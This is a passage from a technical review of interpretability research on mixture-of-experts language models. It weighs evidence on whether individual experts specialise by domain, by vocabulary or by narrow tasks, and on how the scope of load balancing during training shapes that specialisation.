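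An expert can also have clean neurons without being coherent. Each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could respond to one concept, and those concepts could be unrelated. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert related tokens, but Lasy and colleagues disagree.

More direct evidence comes from automatic labels. Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they found the passages in which its output vector, multiplied by its router weight, was longest. A language model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words based on 20 of these passages and the words that the expert made more likely to come next. Another model then used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's passages from ten of other experts' passages. Most labels had F1 scores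 above 0.8.

These scores are not comparable with the 0.49 and 0.60 above. With ten passages of each kind, always answering "yes" scores 0.67. The passages also came from the extremes of each expert's activity. The team processed two million tokens, and an average OLMoE expert would have received about 250,000 of them, but the labels and tests for each expert used only its 40 strongest passages.

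When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to a broader sample of each expert's tokens, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Of the OLMoE labels, 19% scored zero because they were too narrow. Many experts may therefore perform one recognisable task when they affect the model most, and a wider mix of tasks the rest of the time.

In one of the failures that Herbst and colleagues published, the label missed part of the expert's role. The label for this expert, in layer 11 of OLMoE, was about completing abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "Answers" and "jungle".

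### Testing the labels on new sentences

To check whether the labelled experts affect predictions, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts at random and wrote 20 new sentences for each, based only on its label. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should trigger an expert that promotes "room". They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one's output raised the target word's score.

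In most of the sentences, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors, and often it was the largest. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight mostly means that the router selected the expert, and ranking first is stronger evidence.

The team also reports that the experts were not selected at all in 80% of sentences written for other experts. Random routing would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, so this figure alone is not evidence of unusual selectivity. But the router consistently selected the experts in sentences that matched their labels, so the labels evidently do predict when these experts become active. The test measured the experts' direct contributions without removing any of them, so it does not show how much the model depends on them.

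### Closing brackets and completing game terms

The best-known example in the study by Herbst and colleagues is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which is active inside mathematical expressions written in LaTeX and promotes closing brackets there. Selection counts would probably make it look like a maths expert, although its function is to complete the notation. Another labelled expert continues phrases after "and" and "or", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

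To measure this kind of specialisation without labels, the team grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They compared each expert's share of every cluster with its layer's average, on a scale from 0 (same as the average) to 1 (no overlap). They did this separately for the tokens the expert received and the tokens it promoted. The table gives the results for three experts.

| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
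|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The expert for role-playing games mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but it promotes words such as "raid", "dungeon" and "spell". It looks like a general-purpose expert when judged by the tokens it receives, but the tokens it promotes suggest a narrow specialist.

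In the late layers, scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than represent broad domains. Some of the increase in scores is inevitable, because dividing a vocabulary more finely keeps every difference that was already visible and can reveal more (strictly, this holds if every small cluster lies within a larger one). The broad clusters also don't correspond to subjects. The published example from the set of ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "determ", so an expert in law might not stand out at that level either. The examples of individual experts are more convincing than the general trend in scores.

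### Four objections to counting selections

Zhuo and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because both sides counted how often the router selected each expert on text from labelled collections. They raise four objections to this method.

- Researchers choose the categories in advance, so the count tests whether the model agrees with them and can't reveal a different division.
- The available labels, such as "code" or "maths", are too coarse for a layer with 128 experts.
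- A label applies to a whole collection, while the router chooses experts for each token. A maths problem may consist largely of a story about apples or trains, and every word of it counts as maths.
- A count treats all selected experts alike, even if some have a small weight and contribute little.

The last objection has the most independent support, because selection frequency was a poor guide when Dong and colleagues chose which of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep. The other three objections limit what we can conclude from selection counts but don't make them worthless. A strong preference for legal text is still a fact about an expert, even if "legal text" is a crude category. All four objections apply to the Pile check.

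### Dividing a feature's activity among the experts

Zhuo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the activity of a feature $f$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in that output, plus a constant. The activity therefore splits exactly into one part per expert:

$$a_f = w_f \cdot y + b_f = \sum_{i \in K} p_i \bigl(w_f \cdot E_i(x)\bigr) + b_f$$

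Here $w_f$ and $b_f$ are the autoencoder's learned weights and constant for the feature, and $p_i$ is the router's weight for expert $i$, rescaled so that the selected experts' weights sum to one. In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 had rescaled weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and returned (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a feature with $w_f = (2, 1)$ and $b_f = -0.2$, expert 1 contributes 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 and expert 2 contributes 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. The feature's activity is 1.46 + 0.27 − 0.2 = 1.53, and expert 1 provides 84% of the experts' total contribution.

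The team discarded negative contributions, averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens, and rescaled the shares so that all 128 summed to 100%. An expert "dominates" a feature if its share is at least 20%, compared with 0.8% if all experts contributed equally. The table shows how many of the roughly one million features in each layer had a dominant expert.

| Layer (of 48) | No dominant expert | Exactly one | One or two |
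|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0% | 57.4% | 89.9% |
| 30 | 13.6% | 62.1% | 85.1% |
| 46 | 3.7% | 56.7% | 92.7% |

Uneven router weights do not explain this concentration. In layer 30, the largest contributor to an active feature provided 51% of the total on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23%.

However, the very large number of features probably makes dominance more common. A feature that responds only to the operator in a binary search, for example, will appear in similar contexts each time, so the router will tend to select the same eight experts. If their contributions followed the average pattern in layer 30 (51%, 19%, 12% and so on), only one expert would pass the 20% threshold. Broader features might have been shared between experts more often.

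The experts also dominated almost entirely different features, and about 40% of expert pairs in layer 30 had none in common. This follows largely from the first result, because if most features have only one or two dominant experts out of 128, two randomly chosen experts will rarely share any. The low overlap shows that the experts don't duplicate each other, but not that the features of one expert are related.

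### Eleven domains and their subfields

For each expert in layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 features that the expert dominates. GPT-5.5 described the features, then gave each expert a label of at most nine words based on the most frequent words in the descriptions. It then sorted all 128 labels into groups.

| Domain | Experts | Examples of what single experts cover |
|---|---|---|
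| Computing | 28 | Java and Android; front-end web development; system administration |
| Text form | 21 | Punctuation; line breaks; garbled characters |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | Geometry; arithmetic and algebra; statistics |
| Applied science | 18 | Chemistry; anatomy; food and nutrition |
| Language | 8 | Greetings and thanks; idioms |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | Film and other entertainment; history and languages |
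| Entities and identifiers | 7 | Variable names; official bodies |
| Commerce | 5 | Accounting and tax; product listings |
| Safety and advice | 5 | Household advice; refusals |
| Society and law | 5 | Legal proceedings; social policy |
| Time and place | 4 | Dates and durations; weather |

Of the 128 experts, 36 fall under text form, language, or entities and identifiers, which are not subjects in the usual sense. A study that counted selections by subject would have missed these experts. The result also partly supports both older views, because within one layer some experts look like subject specialists and others like specialists in punctuation or names.

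The number of domains means little, because the team asked GPT-5.5 for between 6 and 13 groups, ideally about ten. The subfields are more informative. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the features sampled from expert 50 concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from other experts. The figures were 78.6% and 3.5% for the front-end web expert, 78.1% and 2.0% for geometry, and 59.1% and 6.7% for arithmetic and polynomials. These four experts may be unusually clear cases, since the team did not publish such figures for the other 124.

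Many of the other labels look much more like superposed specialisation. Expert 72 covers "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and others combine Python programming with Star Wars, string manipulation with recipes, or Christian theology with role-playing games. About 15 of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection. The true number of mixed experts is probably higher, because GPT-5.5 had instructions to leave out lighter themes that did not fit into nine words.

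The features that experts share give the domains some further support. In 19 of the 20 pairs of experts with the most features in common, both experts belong to the same domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. This check is partly circular, because experts that share features will have similar words in their descriptions and so are likely to get similar labels. The circularity probably has a limited effect, since even in these 20 pairs the shared features typically made up only about 12% of an expert's total.

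Zhuo and colleagues suggest that computing and maths have so many experts because training data usually contains a lot of both. They can't check this, as Alibaba has not published the mixture of data used to train Qwen3. Their own choice of text could also have contributed. A quarter of it was step-by-step reasoning, which probably gave the autoencoder more maths and code features to find.

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses flat routing, so this arrangement of broad domains and subfields, if real, formed without a two-level router. But the hierarchy exists only in how the labels are grouped. The router has no unit for the 28 computing experts as a group, and it can select one of them alongside seven experts from other domains.

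### Why one study finds scatter and the other finds order

Lasy and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues measured different things in different models, and their results look very different: one expert's 20 main features fall into 11 clusters, while another expert has 87% of its features on Java. Nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same layer, so the explanations below are inferences from how the methods work.

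The most important difference is probably that Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to select an expert, counting every selection equally, while the other study looked at what the expert contributes once selected. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest contributors among the eight selected experts provided 81% of a feature's total on average. Suppose the router selects an expert for Java, where it contributes a lot, and also for injuries and diodes, where it contributes little. That expert would look mixed in a study of selections but specialised in Java in a study of contributions. Herbst's method also favours strong contributions, which may be why it links experts to single tasks.

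*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) supports part of this explanation. It divides the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. In gpt-oss-20b, the first part covers at most 32 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions. Features with different meanings can therefore get similar router scores, but the expert receives the whole hidden state and can process them differently.

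Ye and colleagues describe single experts as polysemantic and look for patterns in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a top expert in each of nine consecutive layers formed groups such as words for "overseas" in English and Chinese. Such groups are bound to be somewhat narrow, because there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of this length and tokens that share one are likely to be very similar.

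The location of the autoencoders adds to the difference. Those that Lasy and colleagues used read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, so they miss any context that attention adds just before the router selects experts. The autoencoder in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B also failed to capture 25% of the variation in the layer's output. If the missing part is less orderly than the rest, the experts appear more orderly than they are.

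An expert's label also depends on how its features are chosen. Lasy and colleagues used 20 features per expert and assigned each feature to only one expert. If three experts all handle legal text, the one with the highest score for a legal feature gets it, and the others may be left with less typical features. Zhuo and colleagues let experts share features, and experts in layer 30 dominated about 9,000 each on average, so a few odd features had little effect on an expert's label.

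Counting clusters also makes an expert look more scattered than naming its main theme does. The arithmetic expert had 59% of its features on its theme. A random sample of 20 would contain about 12 features on the theme and eight on other things. Even if the 12 formed a single cluster, the sample could have as many as nine clusters. A sample from the Java expert would contain about 17 features on its theme and three on other things, so it could have up to four clusters on the same assumption. The choice of measure could therefore explain much of the disagreement about experts like the arithmetic one, but not about experts as coherent as the Java one.

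The number of experts may also matter, since a layer with 128 experts can divide the work more finely than one with 32 or 64. But OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, and their average numbers of clusters were almost the same (10.8 and 11.3). Differences in training could also matter. According to *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, specialisation by meaning does not increase steadily during training.

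A direct test would be to count the clusters among the features that each Qwen3-30B-A3B expert dominates, then repeat the count after shuffling those features among the experts. If the real counts were far below the shuffled ones for most of the 128 experts, specialising in a subfield like Java would be typical. If only a few dozen experts showed this gap, the clear specialists would be exceptions, and most of the layer would resemble expert 72, whose features include algorithms and fitness exercises.

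## Whether the domain pattern is more than vocabulary

A router that sorted purely by word would still appear to have medical experts, because words like "asthma" and "dosage" are more common in medical articles than in recipes.

Researchers can fairly test whether the domain pattern is more than vocabulary in two ways. They can compare how a model processes the same words in different domains, such as commas in medical text and in code, or how it processes translations, which keep the meaning but change the words. Earlier same-word tests by Arnold and colleagues and by Olson and colleagues contradicted Xue and colleagues' claim that routing ignores context, but those tests didn't compare domains.

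### Scoring neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues compared domains with the words held fixed, but they looked at neurons inside the experts rather than at whole experts. They score the importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ for a sample of text $D$ as

$$I_i^e(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \bigl[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\bigr]^2}\;\times\;\lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

- $a_i^e(t)$ is how strongly the neuron responds to token $t$.
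- $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert on that token, which is zero if the expert does not run.
- $w_i^e$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the expert's output, and $\lVert w_i^e \rVert$ is its length.

Suppose that vector has length 2 and the sample has three tokens, to which the neuron would respond with 3, 5 and 10. The router gives its expert weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Multiplying each response by its weight gives 1.5, 1 and 0. The squares of these add up to 3.25, so the score is √3.25 × 2, or about 3.6. The response of 10 adds nothing to the score because the expert did not run on that token. The score is a total rather than an average, so a neuron also scores higher when its expert receives more tokens.

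The team used nine sets of text. Chat, maths, medicine and Chinese each had a free-text set and a multiple-choice set, and code had only a free-text set. For each set, they listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, once for 64 documents and once for 64 others. As reported in the first section, lists from the same set shared 58–74% of their neurons and lists from different sets shared 15–24%, both far more than the 6.25% that two random lists would share.

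### Subject, format and source

Those figures overstate the effect of the subject, because both samples in a set came from the same datasets and had the same format. Comparing free text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject helps separate these influences. The table shows the average overlap across six models and four list sizes, from 1% to 12.5% of neurons. The bottom row was calculated from the team's published averages.

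| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject or language | 61% (free text), 67% (multiple choice) | 35% |
| Different subject or language | 15% (free text), 21% (multiple choice) | about 13% |

Sharing a subject raises the overlap in samples' top neurons from about 13% to 35% when their formats differ, whereas sharing a format adds only two to eight points when their subjects differ. If these effects were additive, samples with the same subject and format would share about 40% of their top neurons, but they share more than 60%. The most likely reason is that they also share datasets, and so have similar phrasing and layout. Another possible reason is that medical exam questions act as a narrow domain of their own.

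Text format can matter a lot for performance. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, disabling the top 10% of neurons for Chinese multiple-choice text cut the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, from 83.6% to 40.0%. Disabling the top 10% for Chinese free text cut it only to 76.4%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, disabling either set brought the score close to chance.

Disabling the top neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to almost zero in all six models, while disabling a random 10% of neurons never lowered the score on any test by more than 16 points. The models clearly need these neurons, but the team tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the damage may not be specific to code. The result also doesn't show whether the neurons deal with the subject or only its vocabulary, because a model that couldn't produce brackets would fail the programming tests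 too.

### Domain neurons and the router's preferences

A domain's top neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts. The tenth of experts with the most of them held 42–74% of each domain's list, depending on the model. To check that these were not the same busy experts every time, Zhou and colleagues kept only the neurons that appeared on exactly one domain's list. They then calculated an enrichment score for each expert $e$ and domain $d$:

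$$F_d^e = \frac{\text{share of the expert's single-domain neurons that belong to } d}{\text{share of the whole layer's single-domain neurons that belong to } d}$$

If half of an expert's single-domain neurons are medical, compared with a tenth across the layer, the expert's enrichment score for medicine is 5. An expert counts as enriched for a domain if its score is above 1 by more than chance would explain. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and these experts held 66–83% of that domain's single-domain neurons.

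The router also selected these experts more often for their own domain when given new text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a domain received 40% of the router's selections for that domain and 14% of its selections for other domains. The difference was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (27% against 23%).

Part of this link is built into the score, since a neuron can gain importance only from tokens the router sends to its expert. When the team corrected for the number of tokens each expert received, the typical correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. This leaves a modest link between the domains whose neurons an expert holds and the domains whose tokens the router sends it.

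The neurons differ between domains by more than routing alone could explain. Suppose an expert contributes 100 neurons to the medical list and 60 to the code list. If its neurons had the same order of importance on all text, all 60 would appear on both lists. Adding up these maximum overlaps over all experts gives an overlap of 29–49% between domains, well above the 15–24% observed. Vocabulary could still explain the difference, because individual neurons can also respond to particular words.

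### The same tokens in different domains

To test whether the domain pattern is more than vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the importance scores using only token types that occurred in every set of text. The table shows the percentage overlap between lists.

| Model | Same domain, all tokens | Different domains, all tokens | Same domain, shared tokens | Different domains, shared tokens | Share of the gap that remains |
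|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 71.7 | 28.8 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 72.7 | 30.5 | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 72.8 | 30.1 | 91% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 33.0 | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 57.8 | 15.2 | 73.6 | 36.3 | 88% |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 85.7 | 48.2 | 74% |

In OLMoE, restricting the comparison to shared tokens raised the overlap between domains from 23.68% to 48.24%. The overlap within domains also rose, so 74–91% of the gap between the two remained. On this measure, token identity accounts for 9–26% of the domain pattern and context for the rest.

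The share of the pattern that the control removes depends on whether the gap between within-domain and between-domain overlap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Measured as a ratio, the control removes 17–36% of the pattern across the six models. In OLMoE, for example, it raised the overlap between domains from 32% to 56% of the overlap within domains.

A bigger limitation is that only 6 to 11 token types passed the filter, and they made up 9–16% of the text. They had to occur in code, English and Chinese, so they are presumably mostly punctuation, digits and line breaks. Such tokens mean little on their own, so context probably matters more for them than for "patient" or "cell". The control also limits the comparison to shared token types without equalising how often each occurs in each domain. If line breaks dominate the shared tokens in code and commas dominate those in medical text,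 some of the remaining gap comes from the tokens themselves.

"Context" can also mean nearby vocabulary. By the middle layers, the representation of a comma after "asthma" contains some information about that word, carried there by attention. The control therefore rules out a model that reacts only to the current token, but not one that reacts to the vocabulary of the whole passage. To separate vocabulary from subject matter, researchers could compare a description of asthma that avoids medical terms with a crime story that uses many of them.

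Routing can reflect differences in context much finer than those between domains. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the experts that a Qwen model used to produce the marker that ends an answer. The routing separated ten competition maths problems, with less than 5% mixing between them. This control is looser because it fixes the token the model is about to write rather than the one it has just read. All ten problems also belong to one domain, so an expert could respond to the details of a problem without specialising in maths.

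### When the pattern forms

Zhou and colleagues also applied the all-token measure to 36 saved versions of OLMoE. After 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of its pre-training, samples from the same domain already shared 71% of their top neurons, compared with 21% for samples from different domains. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points in all 36 versions, including the fine-tuned ones.

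The neurons behind the gap changed a great deal, though, and the rank correlation of neuron importance between the first and last pre-training versions was only 0.34. The ranking of whole experts changed less from one version to the next, so a study of experts alone would have missed much of this shift. After pre-training, most of the change came in the first round of instruction fine-tuning, and further training on people's preferences had little effect.

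Xue's team reported that routing in OpenMoE settled early and then barely changed. Zhou and colleagues later ranked OpenMoE's experts by the number of tokens each received, and found a correlation of just 0.19 between the rankings at 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens of training. The two findings may be compatible, because small shifts between saved versions of the model can add up, and small shifts are enough to reorder experts with nearly equal loads.

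If vocabulary caused the domain gap, the gap should appear early, because the model can tell tokens apart from the start but has to learn to use context. Repeating the shared-token control on the early checkpoints would show whether context contributed more as training progressed.

### The same meaning in different languages

Translations reverse the test, by keeping the meaning and changing nearly all the words. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the $L$ tokens and measured how far the result for the translation, $q'$, differed from the result for the English sentence, $q$:

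$$q = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + q')$$

$$D(q, q') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q'_i \log_2\frac{q'_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence $D$ is 0 if both sentences use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they share no experts. If the English sentence splits its probability 80–20 between two experts and the translation splits it 20–80, $D$ is 0.28. The team corrected for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers, then averaged over all the sentences.

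The model routed translations of the same text quite differently in the first and last layers, but much more similarly in the middle ones. The difference in the last layers makes sense, because the model is about to produce a word in a particular language. It also fits Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that OLMoE's experts are more closely tied to single vocabulary items in later layers.

The convergence in the middle layers seems to depend on how well the model handles the language. Bambara, which all four models handle very poorly, kept its separate routing throughout. In the middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English and reading comprehension was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and a weaker −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, most languages did not converge, although French and Chinese did. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first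 layer, where it used the same few experts for every language.

*RA-MoE* (2026) also reports that routing is more similar across languages in the middle layers. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then disabled the experts that the router used mostly for one language. The table gives the percentage accuracy on maths problems in that language.

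| Layers with disabled experts | Bengali | Swahili | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 54.8 | 84.5 |
| Early | 53.6 | 6.8 | 73.1 |
| Middle | 84.0 | 48.0 | 83.6 |
| Late | 72.4 | 20.4 | 78.4 |

Disabling another language's experts lowered scores by 1.2 points or less on average, so the damage was fairly specific to the language whose experts were disabled. The loss was small in the middle layers, probably in part because they have fewer language-specific experts to disable. German, Spanish and French lost little in any of the three tests.

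In these results, routing depends largely on language in the early and late layers, and largely on something that survives translation in the middle layers. The results don't give a percentage comparable to the 9–26% from the shared-token control. Translations also share some tokens with the original text. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, and its classifier for identifying the language of single tokens was right only 79% of the time.

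The middle layers might route a sentence and its translation similarly because all of these sentences have a similar style, rather than because the two share a subject. Comparing each English sentence with the translation of a different one would test this. If the mismatched pairs diverged as little as the matched ones, routing in the middle layers would depend on neither language nor meaning.

### Whether subject experts work across languages

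Bandarkar and colleagues also compared the routing of English medical and maths text with that of general English text. The differences were greatest in the middle layers, where the differences between languages were smallest. The pattern was weaker than the one for languages. Format may have contributed to it, because the medical and maths text, unlike the general text, consisted of instructions and worked problems.

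A further experiment gives better evidence that the domain pattern is more than vocabulary. The team identified middle-layer experts that the router selected much more often for English maths or medicine than for general text, then raised their routing scores while the model answered questions in other languages. Across three models, average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points on maths in ten languages and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on medicine in 13 languages. If these experts had only handled English medical words, boosting them should not have helped with medical questions in Bengali.

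The gains are small, and the team had to tune the number of experts and the strength of the boost for each model. Boosting experts outside the middle layers lowered performance. The experts may also contribute a more general skill, such as answering exam questions, rather than medical or mathematical knowledge. Boosting the maths experts on medical questions would help to test this.

The team found no expert that specialised both in a subject and in languages other than English, but this might be due to chance because the criterion was strict and few experts met it. An expert had to be selected at least 30 percentage points more often on text in that subject or language than on general English text. Only 22 of about 3,600 experts in Qwen3's middle layers were chosen for the maths experiment.

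### What is still unknown for two-level models

Nobody seems to have published either kind of test for a model with two-level routing. Molodtsov and colleagues show that their groups specialise only for a model trained on images, where one group responded to hands and a rail and others to light or dark objects. For their language models, they report prediction error, load balance and how similar the experts are, none of which can distinguish specialisation by subject from specialisation by vocabulary.

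EMO's health and politics clusters come from ordinary text, in which subject and vocabulary change together. EMO's document pools make it less likely to route by the current word alone, but each pool still depends on the document's tokens. An article full of words like "asthma" and "dosage" could get a medical pool because of its vocabulary, and its commas would then go to medical experts too. Passing the shared-token control would therefore not rule out routing based on the document's vocabulary.

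Researchers could still learn from this control by comparing how EMO and the standard model of Wang, Bhagia and Min route "the", "of" and commas across the 24 web domains. Those domains would provide far more shared tokens than Zhou's team had. If the routing of these tokens varied much more by domain in EMO than in the standard model, the document pool would have made routing depend more on context.

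Testing whether EMO's groups follow a document's subject or its overall vocabulary requires texts that say the same thing in different words. Translations may not work well, because EMO was trained on the same text as OLMoE, and most languages did not converge in OLMoE. Pairs of English texts would work better, such as clinical summaries and their plain-language versions for patients. If the groups follow subjects, EMO should use largely the same experts for both versions, even where the plain one says "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension".

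## How load balancing permits or prevents domain experts

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that load balancing can hinder domain experts. Later experiments support this, except that experts can be used evenly and still specialise by domain if the load only has to be even over enough varied text. Load balancing is the most thoroughly tested explanation of the domain pattern.

### The load-balancing loss

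In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues penalised variation in the experts' loads. Most models now use a simpler penalty:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

- $N$ is the number of experts in the layer.
- $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all the router's selections in the text over which the load must be even.
- $P_i$ is the router's average probability for expert $i$ on the same text, including the tokens for which it selected other experts.

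Training multiplies this penalty by a small weight and adds it to the error in predicting the next token. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 if all experts receive equal shares of the tokens and have equal average routing probabilities, and $N$, the number of experts, if the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence.

The selection counts change in jumps, so training treats $f_i$ as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the effect on a token's score for an expert when each token uses one expert:

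$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_{t,i}} = \frac{N}{T}\, p_{t,i}\Bigl(f_i - \sum_{j} f_j\, p_{t,j}\Bigr)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $s_{t,i}$ and $p_{t,i}$ are token $t$'s score and probability for expert $i$. The bracket is positive when expert $i$ is busier than the average expert, weighted by token $t$'s probabilities, and training then lowers $s_{t,i}$. The formula treats an expert that is busy because the router has collapsed the same as one that is busy because the batch is full of code.

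Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token uses one, and the router confidently sends each of eight subjects to its own expert.

| Text over which the load must be even | Experts' shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One document of code | 100% for one expert, 0% for the rest | 8 |
| Eight equally long documents on eight subjects | 12.5% each | 1 |

The routing is the same in both rows. To bring the first loss down to 1, the router has to spread the code over all eight experts. They can still specialise, but only in things that a single code document contains, such as brackets, line breaks and variable names. If the router has to spread every document this way, each expert has to process part of every document, which favours experts in punctuation and common words. Qiu, Huang and colleagues think this partly explains why the studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns for tokens but not for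 domains (*Demons in the Detail*, 2025).

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that specialised experts can share a batch evenly when each token uses one expert. The second row is an example of this result. The proof shows that such a division exists, but not that training will find it.

### From a few sequences to the whole batch

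A training batch can contain a thousand sequences, but engineers split it across many chips, each of which processes a micro-batch of only a few sequences at a time. When Qiu's team wrote their paper, most open-source training software calculated the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Engineers often fill a micro-batch with text from one domain, which makes it similar to the single code document above.

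Qiu and colleagues had the chips share their selection counts, so that each used the experts' shares for the whole batch ($\bar f_i$) instead of its own ($f_i^{(m)}$). With $M$ micro-batches, the two versions are

$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\sum_{i} f_i^{(m)} P_i^{(m)}, \qquad L_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\sum_{i} \bar f_i\, P_i^{(m)}$$

If eight chips each hold one of the eight documents, the first version gives 8 and the second gives 1. The chips only have to exchange one number per expert. When there are too few chips to process a batch at once, a running total of the counts is a good approximation.

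The team trained models of three sizes with narrow and wide balancing scopes.

| Model (total parameters) and training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
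| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

The wider scope gave better results on every measure in the table. Widening it to about 128 sequences achieved most of the gain. In the smallest model, widening the scope from two sequences to eight helped more than increasing the experts per token from four to six, which takes 50% more expert computation.

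Nearly all of the gain from a wider scope comes from the variety of the text, rather than from the larger number of tokens, which makes the counts less noisy. To separate the two effects, Qiu's team calculated the experts' shares from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and well below the 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches.

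Reducing the weight of the load-balancing loss helped less than computing it over more sequences. With four sequences balanced together, cutting the weight to a half or an eighth lowered perplexity by only about 0.01.

Switching to the wide scope partway through training helped, but less than using it from the start. In a longer run of the smallest model, balancing two sequences together throughout training gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing 512 gave 7.199. Switching from two to 512 after a tenth of training gave 7.283, just over half of the gain from using 512 throughout, and switching halfway gave a third of it. The experts seem to keep part of their early division of labour. By contrast, the late version of EMO acquired most of its domain subsets in the last 5% of training. However, those subsets are a different measure from perplexity, and EMO's document pools exert a much stronger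 pressure than a relaxed penalty does.

### What happened to the domain patterns

With micro-batch balancing, the experts' selection frequencies on English literature were nearly equal. A few were slightly higher on code and maths, but none exceeded 0.15. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths. The router also gave higher scores to the experts it selected, especially in domains where selection was concentrated on a few of them.

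Code and Chinese text had hardly any frequently used experts in common. But general Chinese text, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many, which suggests that language mattered more than subject for the Chinese text. General English text had few strongly preferred experts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on selection frequency, which is the weakest of the three meanings of specialisation in the first section. They didn't remove the maths experts or control for vocabulary.

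Still, the comparison is good causal evidence, because the team changed the balancing scope while keeping the architecture and training text the same. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also found stronger domain patterns with balancing over whole batches. Later models, including the one in the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), have adopted this wider scope, and Wang, Bhagia and Min needed it to train EMO stably. Lasy and colleagues' argument that balancing scatters each subject over many experts therefore applies mainly to models that balance over a narrow scope.

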